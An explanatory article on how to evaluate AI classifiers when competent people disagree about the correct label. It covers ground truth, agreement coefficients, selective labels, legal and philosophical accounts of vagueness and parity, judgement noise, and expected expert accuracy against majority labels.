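# Mistakes and judgement calls: evaluating AI when humans have no clear correct answer

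## What is the difference between a mistake and a judgement call?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into categories, such as photographs of moles into cancerous and benign, or online comments into toxic and acceptable. Developers usually evaluate a classifier by measuring how often its answers match those people have given for the same items. A mismatch is a mistake if the people's answers record a fact. But when competent people disagree about an item, a mismatch may mean only that the classifier's answer matched some people's answers and not others', and it is much less clear what a correct output would be.

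An article on AI errors by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton contrasts two cases. In the first, a semi-autonomous car slams on its brakes because its software has mistaken a harvest moon for a red traffic light. In the second, a human banker refuses a loan to an applicant with very little credit history, while an AI tool would grant it. The puzzle would be the same if the AI tool refused the loan.

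Something close to the moon case has happened. In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video in which the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, repeatedly mistook a low moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* reproduced the clip. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, lists the incident alongside a report that the cars had also misread billboards and Burger King signs.

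The braking was clearly a mistake, because anyone who looks up can see that the object in the sky is the moon. The driver, the engineers and the company's lawyers would all agree. The refusal is less clear-cut, because two experienced loan officers could read the same file and disagree. One might be impressed by the steady income, while the other might be unwilling to lend on so short a record. Their answers also depend on things outside the file, such as how much the bank wants new borrowers and how it weighs a default against turning away a good customer. The applicant may feel wronged, and may be right, but it is hard to say what evidence would prove it.

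The moon case is a *categorical error*, meaning an output that is wrong by a standard competent people share. On the facts given, the loan refusal is a *judgement call*, meaning a choice on which competent, informed and careful people differ, with no agreed way to show one of them wrong. A judgement call is still open to criticism. If the system had refused the loan because it mixed up two applicants' files, that would be a mistake.

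### How people evaluate a classifier

The usual procedure starts with a collection of *items*, such as comments from a website. *Labellers*, who may be specialists or paid members of the public, give each item an answer, called a *label*. If several people label the same item, the developers commonly keep the *majority label*, the answer most of them chose. The resulting answers are the *ground truth* and are treated as correct from then on. Florian Jaton, a scholar who spent 30 months embedded with AI teams, writes in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (Issues in Science and Technology) that computer scientists then build the program using one part of the labels and hold back the rest to test it. *Accuracy* is the share of test items on which the program's output equals the ground-truth label. A program that matches on 900 of 1,000 test comments has an accuracy of 90%.

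Scoring a program against the majority label counts every mismatch equally. Suppose three moderators read a sarcastic comment and two of them call it toxic. The majority label is "toxic", which leaves out the third moderator's view. A program that labels the comment non-toxic, as she did, loses one point, the same as a program that labels a cake recipe toxic.

Accuracy also counts errors in opposite directions as if they were the same. A *false positive* is a false alarm, and a *false negative* is a miss. Suppose two programs check 1,000 photographs of moles, of which 50 show cancer. The first misses 40 of the cancers and never flags a benign mole, so it makes 40 errors and scores 96%. The second misses 5 cancers and flags 95 benign moles, so it makes 100 errors and scores 90%. Most patients would want the second program, since an unnecessary biopsy of a mole is a small harm and a missed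 cancer may be fatal. So even when every label is a matter of fact, the evaluation can involve a value judgement about how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

### Measuring how far labellers agree

Before trusting a ground truth, developers often check whether the labellers agreed with one another. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading, because two people who both say "yes" to nearly everything will agree most of the time without looking. An *agreement coefficient* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two labellers, which Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, set out as

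κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The top of the fraction is the agreement the pair achieved beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two loan officers, A and B, decide separately on the same 100 applications:

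| | B approves | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A approves | 60 | 10 |
| A refuses | 10 | 20 |

The officers agree on 60 + 20 = 80 applications, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each officer approves 70% of the time. If they decided independently of each other and of the files, both would approve in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and both would refuse in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the officers' agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

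The correction can make a large difference. Imagine another pair who both approve 80 of 100 applications and disagree on the other 20, with each refusing ten that the other approves. They also agree 80% of the time, but because each approves 90% of applicants, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is about −0.11. The bank cares about whom to refuse, and this pair never refuse the same person. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels.

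Kappa measures how much people differ, but not why. We would expect a low value both from careful officers facing hard applications and from officers who were not paying attention. Even a high value does not make the labels true, since two people with the same training can miss the same thing.

### What could prove a label wrong?

A more useful way to sort labels is to ask what evidence could overturn them.

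| What could prove the label wrong | Example of a label | How the check works |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement | "The traffic light is red" | Look again, or use a better instrument |
| A later outcome | "This borrower will default" | Wait |
| An explicit rule | "This form lacks a required signature" | Compare the item with the rule |
| Expert opinion | "This X-ray shows pneumonia", with no further test available | Ask more experts |
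| Nothing beyond opinion | "This joke is offensive" | None; more opinions only show how views divide |

The order runs roughly from firm checks to none, and it depends more on the check available in each case than on the subject matter. A label can gain a check or lose one just as easily. For example, a dermatologist's view of a photographed mole is expert opinion until a laboratory examines the tissue, and after that, the test result can contradict it.

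In lending, for example, a bank can see whether an approved loan is repaid, but a refused loan has no outcome to observe because the applicant never receives the money. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) reports that the American lender LendingClub received 390,644 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans. The other 337,277 applications, 86% of the total, were rejected and so have no repayment record.

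In what researchers call the problem of *selective labels*, earlier human decisions determine which items get a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where if a judge detains a defendant, no one can learn whether that person would have returned to court. It also cites findings that testing lending algorithms only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents how accurate the algorithms are for everyone who applies.

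A toy example from Mansouri, restated here in terms of accuracy, shows how badly such a test can mislead. Suppose outcomes exist for a quarter of all applicants, and half of those repaid. A program that always predicts repayment and a program that always predicts default both score 50% on the records. If every applicant without a record would have repaid, the true accuracies are 87.5% and 12.5%. If all of them would have defaulted, the figures are reversed. Collecting more records of the same kind would not show which program is more accurate.

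Some missing outcomes can be recovered. A hospital may not know how a patient fared because she went elsewhere for later care, and linking the two sets of records would fill the gap. In experiments where Mansouri hid known loan repayment outcomes, recovering a well-chosen 16% or so of them removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity about a program's largest errors, compared with 16% when the choice was random. Recovery is possible only if the outcome exists. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that are created only by acceptance and are undefined for anyone rejected. A refused loan seems to be the undefined kind. Whether the applicant would have repaid can be estimated from similar borrowers, but there was never a loan for the applicant to repay.

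Medicine has the same difficulty, with higher stakes. Doctors tend to order the definitive test, the *reference standard*, only for patients who already look ill, so estimates of how well a cheaper test performs are based on an unrepresentative group. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical statisticians have long studied this as verification bias. In intensive care, the outcome itself can be unknowable. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, examined records of 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or because another fatal complication came first.

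Developers have sometimes labelled all such patients as bad outcomes. A program trained on those labels largely learns when doctors tend to stop treatment, rather than the patient's chances of recovery. Shen and colleagues instead asked three to five experts per patient to estimate the probability of recovery had treatment continued. They did not treat these estimates as ground truth, and they scored the programs separately on patients with known and unknown outcomes. This separation mattered because programs that ranked the known cases about equally well could give quite different probabilities for the unknown ones. For most of this cohort, the chance of recovery had become a question for expert opinion, because no later fact could show which expert was right.

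### Is every ground truth a construction?

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that every ground truth is a human construction. Somebody decides where and when to observe, which features to record, what the categories are and who assigns them, and different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. They say this holds for expert readings, crowd votes and synthetic data, and also for measurements, so it includes the tasks at the top of the table, where instruments settle the answer.

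One catalogue of craters on Mars counted an impact as "fresh" only if there were images of the spot from before and after the crater appeared. A recent crater with no earlier image was therefore labelled not fresh, whatever it looked like. A popular test dataset on mushrooms labels each one edible or poisonous, but the field guide behind it also included mushrooms of unknown edibility, which the dataset's makers labelled poisonous. That is sensible advice for someone picking mushrooms to eat, but a poor basis for scoring a program, which loses a point for answering "edible" about a harmless mushroom that nobody had tested. The dataset no longer shows which mushrooms were the unknown ones, so nobody can use it to rescore the programs.

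Högberg and colleagues describe a program that maps the surface of Mars for a rover landing. The program reached 74% accuracy when the ground truth had 14 terrain types, and a newly trained one reached 92% after the investigators merged the types into 5. Högberg and colleagues say the right ground truth depends on what the mission planners need to distinguish.

The mapping team's own summary differs in two details. Barrett, Balme and colleagues (2020), in *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*, report 74.15% and 92.33% for one final run of one program, scored with the full list of classes and then with similar classes grouped. The figures are also averages of *intersection over union*, a stricter measure than accuracy. For each terrain type, this measure divides the number of pixels that both the program and the human labellers assigned to that type by the number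 that either of them did. If each marks 100 pixels as ripples and 80 of those coincide, the score for ripples is 80 out of 120, or 67%.

If anything, these corrections make the example stronger. The program's map of Mars was the same for both scores, and 18 points came from redrawing the categories. Barrett and colleagues also checked a sample of locations, where the choice of standard changed the result even more. They found 53% correct when judging single pixels, 72% when they considered the landscape of the area as a whole, and 88% when they also grouped the classes.

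Högberg and colleagues answer four opposing views. Some practitioners hold that their datasets are simply the best available representation of natural facts. Högberg and colleagues reply that anyone who goes through the steps of making a dataset will find choices that could have gone otherwise. Another view treats the expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a sensor who neutrally records what is there. The paper cites evidence that medical experts differ from one another and from their own earlier readings of the same case. Others hope that more data, or more kinds of data, will solve the problem. Högberg and colleagues reply that performance may improve but the choices remain. Finally, some object that documenting all these choices takes too much work. They concede that it takes work but say it is necessary for knowing where a program is fit for use, and they recommend that developers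 build several ground truths for the same problem and compare results on each.

Disagreement among experts does not show that a question has no correct answer. If two radiologists disagree about a tumour and a biopsy later finds one, their disagreement shows that experts are fallible, but the tumour was there whatever they thought. The broader thesis is convincing, but it does not make every mismatch a matter of opinion. People chose the category "traffic light" and could have defined it to include or exclude borderline cases, such as a flashing warning lamp at a level crossing, but no definition useful to a driver would include the moon. Whether a label is right under the scheme is a separate question from whether the scheme suits its purpose. The undated crater, for example, is correctly labelled under the catalogue's definition, but that label may still misdescribe the actual feature on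 Mars.

### A range, and outputs that contain both

The Mars program also shows that there is no sharp border between mistakes and judgement calls. It did very well on distinctive terrain such as ripples and boulder fields. It mostly confused types within the same broad group, either grades of bedrock or grades of loose ground. According to the team, this is because many of these surfaces vary continuously, so no one can sort them into types with complete reliability. Calling a boulder field a stretch of ripples is close to the moon case, while choosing between two neighbouring grades of roughness where one shades into the other is close to the loan case. Many pixels fall between these two cases, and the single figure of 74% covers them all.

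Decisions about people vary in the same way. If 99 of 100 careful loan officers would approve an application, a refusal is nearly a mistake, though the lone dissenter may have noticed something the others missed. If they split 60 to 40, it is hard to call either side mistaken based on the count alone.

A single output can also contain both a categorical error and a judgement call. Suppose the lender's system reads a monthly income of 5,200 as 520, and separately treats two years of credit history as too short. The misread income is a categorical error, which anyone can confirm from the payslip. The weight given to a short history is a judgement call, and it may be enough for the system to refuse the application even after someone corrects the income. A radiology report also contains both if it names the wrong lung and recommends a repeat scan in six months when a colleague would have waited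 twelve. A reviewer has to assess each part of such an output separately and ask what could prove it wrong. If the reviewer marked the whole refusal "incorrect", the lender wouldn't know whether to fix its document reader or rethink its lending policy.

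## Why do some questions have no clear correct answer?

Someone reviewing a refused loan can check the applicant's income against a payslip, but no document shows how much a short credit history should count. Some questions are hard only because a document is missing, while others stay hard even when the reviewer has every document. Why a question is hard determines what could settle it, and therefore what would make an output wrong.

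### Four sources of difficulty

The simplest reason is *missing information*. A chest X-ray might show a shadow that could be a new infection or an old scar. The doctor could probably tell which by comparing it with an X-ray from last year, but nobody has one. The question has a correct answer, but the doctor can't determine it from the information available.

An item is *ambiguous* if people can reasonably interpret it, or the question about it, in more than one way. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. Yes and no can both be right, depending on what the labeller understands "Cheesehead" to mean. An American labeller may know it as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch labeller may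 know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes.

A category has a *vague* boundary if people know what it means but not exactly where it stops. Suppose a labeller has to sort people into middle-aged and not middle-aged, and one of them is 41. The labeller knows his exact age, but somebody still has to decide where middle age begins, and could reasonably set the line a few years higher or lower.

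People with *conflicting values* may reach different answers even when they agree on the facts and the wording. Suppose two moderators review a photograph of people killed in an air strike. Both know where it was taken and that the site's rule requires them to weigh public interest against the victims' dignity. One keeps the photograph and the other removes it because they disagree about which matters more.

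Guerdan and colleagues distinguish ambiguous instructions, which do not give enough information to identify a single interpretation, from vague ones, which do not indicate where to draw the line. Fixing one problem can leave the other in place. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses written criteria that OpenAI gives one model for grading another's answers for political bias. One criterion, asymmetric coverage, identifies what kind of thing to look for, but it could still be unclear how lopsided an answer has to be before it counts.

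For items of either kind, Guerdan and colleagues define a *valid response set*, which contains every answer that is correct on at least one reasonable interpretation of the instructions. An output is wrong only if it falls outside the set. Both "yes" and "no" are in the set for the Cheesehead sentence, so neither is an error. The interpretations have to be reasonable, because if any interpretation were allowed, no answer could be wrong. The set also covers only one item at a time. A system that labels the sentence harmless on Monday and derogatory on Tuesday gives a permitted answer on both days, but its users would have good reason to complain about the inconsistency.

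Real disputes often have more than one of these causes. Two loan officers may lack an applicant's rent records, disagree about what counts as a "short" credit history, and disagree about how much risk the bank should take. Supplying the records and defining "short" would remove part of the disagreement. Philosophers and legal theorists differ over whether the rest has a correct answer.

### Hart on the edges of a rule

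Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. In *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) uses this example to explain how people can disagree about a rule they all understand. Cars, buses and motorcycles are clearly vehicles. Bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share some features with them but lack others, and no convention settles whether they count. Hart calls this uncertainty about borderline cases *open texture*. He thinks guides to interpretation can reduce it but never remove it, because the guides also use general words that need interpreting.

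Questions can lack a clear answer because of language, but also because rule-makers cannot foresee every case and have not fully decided what they want until a case comes up. Hart's example is a child's electric toy car. When the town banned vehicles from the park, it put peace ahead of drivers' convenience. It did not choose between peace and children's pleasure, because nobody had thought of toy cars. Whoever rules on the toy car has to make that choice for the first time, so a question that seems to be about the word "vehicle" also involves a conflict of values.

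Hart calls this freedom *discretion*, but he thinks some decisions are still better than others. The official must be able to defend the toy car's resemblance to the plain cases as relevant and close enough. Hart makes a similar point about a regulator who has to set a "fair rate" for a vital service. A rate is wrong if it is so high that it exploits the public's need for the service, or so low that the company has no reason to operate. Between these extremes, Hart thinks different rates can be reasonable compromises among competing interests, with none uniquely correct.

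On this account, an output is wrong if it contradicts a plain case, as when an official lets a bus into the park. It is also wrong if no relevant reason supports it, as when the official bans a toy car because it is red.

A ruling can be final and still be mistaken. Hart imagines a game with a scorer whose rulings are final. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the ruling is mistaken because the scoring rule has a settled core. In a different game, which he calls "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so no ruling could be a mistake. A majority label resembles a ruling in the first game. Developers treat it as final when they calculate accuracy, but it can still be wrong about a plain case.

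Hart also warns against removing discretion by choosing a few features and applying them whatever the consequences. That approach settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake in them. Guerdan and colleagues describe an equivalent in labelling, where a guideline could define a comment as derogatory if it contains a word from a set list. Every comment would then have one correct label, but a poor list would make the evaluation misleading.

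The American legal scholar Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's words alone could settle even the cases that seem clear. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample of a working truck that serves as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from clear that a ban on vehicles in a park should keep it out, and Fuller argued that we have to consult the rule's purpose to decide. If he is right, an AI's output can match the wording of a guideline and still be wrong. Many cases would still be clear, such as a bus full of passengers, which falls under both the words of the ban and any likely purpose behind it.

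### Dworkin's case for right answers

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that lawyers give up on correct answers too early. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues Tim to enforce it. Very few of the legislators had thought about Sundays, and the community is divided over whether signing a contract on one is sacrilegious. Dworkin argues that there may well be a right answer about whether the contract is valid.

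Uncertainty about a question doesn't show that it has no correct answer. For example, we may never know whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, even though he either did or didn't.

A murder is a physical event, whereas "sacrilegious" is a vague word. But Dworkin argues that a statute containing a vague word can still have a definite effect, because lawyers also have principles for interpreting statutes. One possible principle is that a vague word changes the law only in the cases it indisputably covers. A Sunday contract is not indisputably sacrilegious, so Tom's contract would be valid. Dworkin uses this principle as an illustration and does not recommend it.

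A more serious objection is that lawyers might know every fact and still disagree, and then it seems nothing could make one of them right. Dworkin answers with an imaginary game in which scholars discuss Dickens's character David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Strict rules let them assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, which leaves a great many questions about David without an answer. Looser rules let them assert whatever fits the established story better than its denial does. Many more questions then have answers, and players who disagree can still recognise better and worse arguments. A few questions, such as David's blood type, remain unanswerable because nothing in the novel bears on them.

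Dworkin thinks law is like the looser game. In his view, a claim about Tom's contract is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it over the opposite claim. The best justification is the one that fits the settled law best or, if two fit equally well, the one that is better as political morality. He expects ties in fit to be "so rare as to be exotic" in a developed legal system, and cases with no right answer to be rarer still.

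On Dworkin's account, an output can therefore be wrong even if competent lawyers split evenly over it and nobody can prove it wrong. If Tim had the better case, a judge who enforced the contract made a mistake.

This view requires facts about which justification is better, beyond physical facts and facts about what people think. Dworkin does not try to show in this essay that such moral facts exist, and he admits that he has not ruled out a good argument against him. His game also suggests that his case is weakest where there is little material to draw on, since the number of unanswerable questions about David depends partly on how much Dickens wrote. A court can draw on a huge body of statutes and past judgments, while someone labelling jokes as offensive may have a single page of instructions. Dworkin could therefore be right that most lawsuits have a correct answer, even if the labeller's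 question, like the question of David's blood type, has none.

### Gallie on contested concepts

Dworkin adds that "sacrilegious" may not be vague in the way "middle-aged" is. People who argue about whether a man of 41 is middle-aged share one idea of middle age, but people who argue about sacrilege may have different ideas of what it is. The philosopher W. B. Gallie had earlier named concepts of this sort in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), which contrasts two disputes about a picture. People who disagree about whether the artist used oils or tempera agree about what the words mean, but people who disagree about whether the picture is a work of art may be disagreeing about what a work of art is.

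Gallie explains the idea with an invented championship in a game like skittles. There are no points or official judges, and the champions are whichever team plays the game best. One team specialises in speed, another in accuracy, and others in swerve or spin. Supporters of each team sincerely believe that their team are the true champions and try to win over the rest. They all have evidence, since their team really is the fastest or the most accurate, but there is no general principle for ranking speed against accuracy.

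He sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

- It expresses approval of some achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders.
- What counts as an achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
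- All sides trace their use back to a shared model, such as an admired early team.
- Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or improve what the model achieved.

The last two are there to exclude plain confusion, in which people use one word for two different things and have no real dispute.

Democracy is one of his real examples. For some people it mainly means that a majority can choose and remove the government. For others it means that every citizen has an equal chance of reaching office, or that citizens continuously take part in political life. A country might do well on one of these and badly on another.

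The label "undemocratic" can be wrong about the facts, for example if the labeller believes a country held no election when it did. It can also be wrong by the labeller's own stated standard. If it is wrong in neither way, marking it as an error means taking a side in the dispute over what "democratic" means. A developer can avoid the disagreement by writing a strict definition, but accuracy would then measure agreement with the developer's side.

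Gallie's argument has a gap because he designed the championship so that no principle could decide it, then argued that art and democracy resemble it, while conceding that none of his real examples fits the conditions perfectly. He also left open whether competition over the word "democracy" improves anything or only makes conflict worse. Some contested questions break down into narrower ones that people can answer. For example, people can check whether a country's last election had more than one candidate, even if they can't settle whether the country is democratic.

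### Chang on options that are on a par

A question can be hard even for one person who knows everything relevant. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang discusses choices in which each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. She argues that in some of these choices, the options compare in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equally good. She has since applied her theory to AI design.

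She relies mainly on the *small-improvement argument*. Suppose you are choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now.

1. You taste both and judge that the pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. You add whipped cream to the pie, and it tastes better than it did before.
3. You compare the improved pie with the sorbet and judge that it is still not better than the sorbet.
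4. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, anything better than the plain pie would also have been better than the sorbet. The improved pie is not better than the sorbet, so the two were not equally good.
5. The plain pie is therefore neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

Step 4 works like a pair of scales. If two parcels balance exactly, adding a coin to one tips the scales. If they do not tip, either the parcels were not in balance or the scales are too crude to register a coin.

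One explanation is that we are ignorant. One option is better, or the two are equal, but we can't tell, as if we were weighing them on crude scales. Chang replies that you are the authority on what tastes better to you, so there is no hidden fact to discover. If your palate is imprecise, you can add more cream to one dessert until the improvement is unmistakable. For weightier choices, she argues that we need only practical certainty, such as being sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights to carry on to work. You can be just as sure that neither option is better and that they are not equal. This seems more convincing for desserts than for loans, where a default may later show that the loan officer was wrong.

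Some options are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common unit measures them both, but this alone doesn't explain why a question has no clear answer. Chang agrees that there is no unit for comparing the intellectual satisfaction of one career with the financial security of another. But we can often rank things without a unit. For example, we can tell that a lifetime achievement does more for your well-being than a slice of pie without measuring either.

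*Incomparability* is the stronger claim that no comparison between the options holds. Chang objects that people reason their way through hard choices and sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option. She thinks that conclusion would have no basis if the options could not be compared. Joseph Raz, who defends incomparability, holds that wanting a pear can make it rational to choose the pear over an incomparable banana. Chang answers that if the want is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison and made the pear better, and if it is not relevant, introducing it changes the choice being made.

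The remaining rival explanation is *indeterminacy*. "Better" may be vague, as "middle-aged" is, so that there is no fact about whether one option is better than, worse than or equal to the other. Chang replies that it would then be rational to pick an answer arbitrarily, as an official might pick 40 as the start of middle age. But in a hard choice, she argues, a substantive question remains open even after someone has picked an answer this way.

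This reply is the most disputed part of her case. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so she also uses a *chaining argument* to show that the options are comparable. In the dessert example, it starts with a thimbleful of sorbet, which is clearly worse than a generous slice of pie and so comparable with it. If we add sorbet one spoonful at a time, no single spoonful seems enough to make the two incomparable, so a full bowl must also be comparable with the pie. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument depends on vagueness in "comparable". The same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand stays a heap down to the last grain, since removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap.

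Chang rejects the rival explanations and concludes that the pie and the sorbet are *on a par*, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She describes parity as a difference that has a size but no direction. The pie and the sorbet differ in tastiness by some amount, but the difference favours neither.

If two options are on a par, choosing either is not a mistake. It would be a mistake to choose a third option worse than both, or to report that one of the pair is better. The small-improvement test can also be applied to a bank that can fund only one of two applicants, one with a high income and a short credit record, the other with a modest income and a long record. If raising one applicant's income by £20 a month would settle the choice, the applicants were nearly equal. If loan officers would be just as undecided, that is some evidence of parity,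 although vagueness or unreliable officers could produce the same result.

### Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein on noise

Unreliable judgement may be a far more common explanation than these theories suggest. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) argue that professionals often disagree for no good reason. They define *noise* as unwanted variability in judgements that should be the same, as when two doctors give identical patients different diagnoses.

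On matters of judgement, people expect competent professionals to disagree, but only within limits. *Noise*, as quoted in the study guide SuperSummary, places these matters between fact and opinion and characterises them by "the expectation of bounded disagreement". Matters of taste are different because two people can disagree without either being wrong. *Arguing with experts* (Kaiser and Rudin, 2021) gives the example of a disagreement about whether a rollercoaster was scary. Noise is the unwanted spread found when someone measures professionals' judgements, and it can be much wider than the disagreement people expect.

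The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described two such measurements in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021). In one, 208 American federal judges read descriptions of the same 16 crimes and set a sentence for each. The average sentence was about seven years, and two judges picked at random typically differed by about four years. In the other, an insurance company had its underwriters price the same realistic cases. Its executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual difference was roughly five times as large.

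Some of this spread arises because some judges are generally harsher than others. Judges also differ over particular kinds of case, with one especially severe on fraud and another on violence against the elderly. Kahneman considers these individual patterns the largest source of the spread. The same person's judgments also vary from one occasion to the next. Kahneman says that judges tend to be harsher on hot days, and that doctors are more likely to prescribe antibiotics in the afternoon, when they are tired.

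Noise adds to error even when the average judgement is right. Kahneman gives the formula

total error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, noise is the standard deviation of the errors, and total error is the average of the squared errors. A review of *Noise* in the Los Angeles Review of Books gives the example of two offenders who should each get five years but receive three and seven. The errors are −2 and +2, so bias is 0, noise is 2, and total error is 0² + 2² = 4. A court that gave both offenders six years would be harsher but more accurate, with a bias of 1, noise of 0, and total error of 1.

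This is a strong challenge to anyone who appeals to open texture or parity whenever experts disagree. A radiologist who reads the same X-ray differently on two days has not changed her concept of pneumonia, and it is little comfort to an offender who draws the stricter judge that sentencing involves conflicting values. Even where a judge could defend several sentences, there is a strong case for treating like offenders alike. On this account, an individual output is suspect if something irrelevant, such as the weather, produced it, and a whole system is at fault if people with identical cases get very different results. This also explains what is wrong with a program that gives different answers about the Cheesehead sentence on Monday and Tuesday, even though each answer is permissible.

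But the formula assumes there is a true value from which to measure error. Kahneman compares judgement to shooting at a target. From the back of the target, you can see how widely the shots are scattered without knowing where the bullseye is. Similarly, an organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers. But you also can't tell from the scatter whether there is a bullseye. If three years and seven years are both defensible prison sentences, the four-year gap may be unfair even though neither sentence is an error.

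The measured spread in sentences also includes causes that deserve different treatment. A judge who is severe on violence against the elderly may have carefully considered reasons, while nobody would defend a sentence that depended on the temperature. Imposing one rule on every judge would reduce the spread, but it would also settle the disagreement about values in favour of whoever wrote the rule.

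### What agreement and disagreement can prove

Disagreement among experts does not show that a question has no correct answer. When two radiologists disagree about whether a patient has a tumour, the patient either has one or does not, even if no one ever performs a biopsy. Historians disagree about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, but he either did or did not.

Agreement among labellers doesn't show that a question has a clear correct answer either. If a developer recruited ten labellers from Wisconsin, where the Packers play, all ten might call the Cheesehead sentence harmless, while ten from the Netherlands might all call it derogatory. The sentence is ambiguous even if everyone in each group agrees.

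## What does an accuracy score measure when experts disagree?

When experts disagree, accuracy against the majority label measures how often a program gives the same answer as most members of one panel. A program that scores 86% differed from the majority on 14% of its answers, which may not all be mistakes. A competent expert might also score 86% on the same test, because experts who disagree with one another can't all match the majority. To interpret the program's score, we need to know what an expert would get.

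### The coin-toss model

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate an expert's score by treating the expert as a biased coin. Suppose five radiologists read an X-ray and three of them see pneumonia, so the majority label is "pneumonia". A sixth radiologist with similar training who reads the same X-ray has roughly a 60% chance of matching that label, like a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

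The model rests on three assumptions:

- The ground truth is the majority label of people trained for the task.
- A new expert picks the majority label with probability *p*, which is the share of the panel that chose it.
- The label an expert gives one item does not affect the label she gives another.

If every item has the same *p*, the expert's expected accuracy is simply *p*. If *p* varies, her expected accuracy is the average of *p* over all the items. Here is an example with 100 X-rays, which also shows how someone would do by tossing a fair coin:

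| Panel's vote | Items | *p* | Expected matches for an expert | Expected matches for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 | 25 |
| 4–1 | 30 | 0.8 | 24 | 15 |
| 3–2 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 86 | 50 |

The expert's expected accuracy is 86%. She loses the other 14 points only on X-rays that divided the panel, and her colleagues may not consider any of those answers mistakes.

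The table also shows which X-rays best distinguish an expert from a guesser. The expert beats the coin by 25 matches on the 50 unanimous X-rays, but by only 2 on the 20 X-rays with a 3–2 vote. When only two doctors have read an X-ray and they disagree, a coin toss always matches one of them.

Luck also affects the score, especially in small tests. For *N* items with the same *p*, the standard error of the accuracy score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). With 100 items and *p* = 0.6, that is about 5 percentage points, and the expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more, compared with a 99% chance if *p* = 0.9. With only ten items and *p* = 0.6, she would score at least 80% about 17% of the time, and even a fair coin would do so about 5% of the time.

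Mixtures like the one in the table occur in practice. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025) reports that a panel of pathologists agreed completely on 424 of 792 cases (53.5%), and that at least five of them agreed on 90.9%. The panel's diagnosis differed from the local pathologist's in 14.9% of cases, so a program that always matched the panel would be marked wrong in those cases if it were scored against the local pathologist's reports.

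A developer with only one label per item can't calculate *p*, and the absence of recorded disagreement doesn't mean that *p* is 1. Elangovan and colleagues make the same point about adjudication, where a third doctor settles a disagreement between two others. The third doctor's answer becomes the ground truth, but it is still one opinion, and a different adjudicator might have decided differently.

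### Two systems that both score 90%

Suppose two systems take the 100-item test and each matches 90 of the majority labels. Splitting the results by how far the experts agreed gives very different pictures:

| Panel's vote | Items | System A matches | System B matches | Expected for an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 4–1 | 30 | 30 | 26 | 24 |
| 3–2 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
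| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 | 86 |

System A contradicts all five radiologists on ten X-rays, so it may have missed ten collapsed lungs that they all saw. Whenever System B disagrees with the majority, at least one radiologist agrees with it. A hospital would have good reason to prefer System B, but it couldn't use the accuracy score to choose between them.

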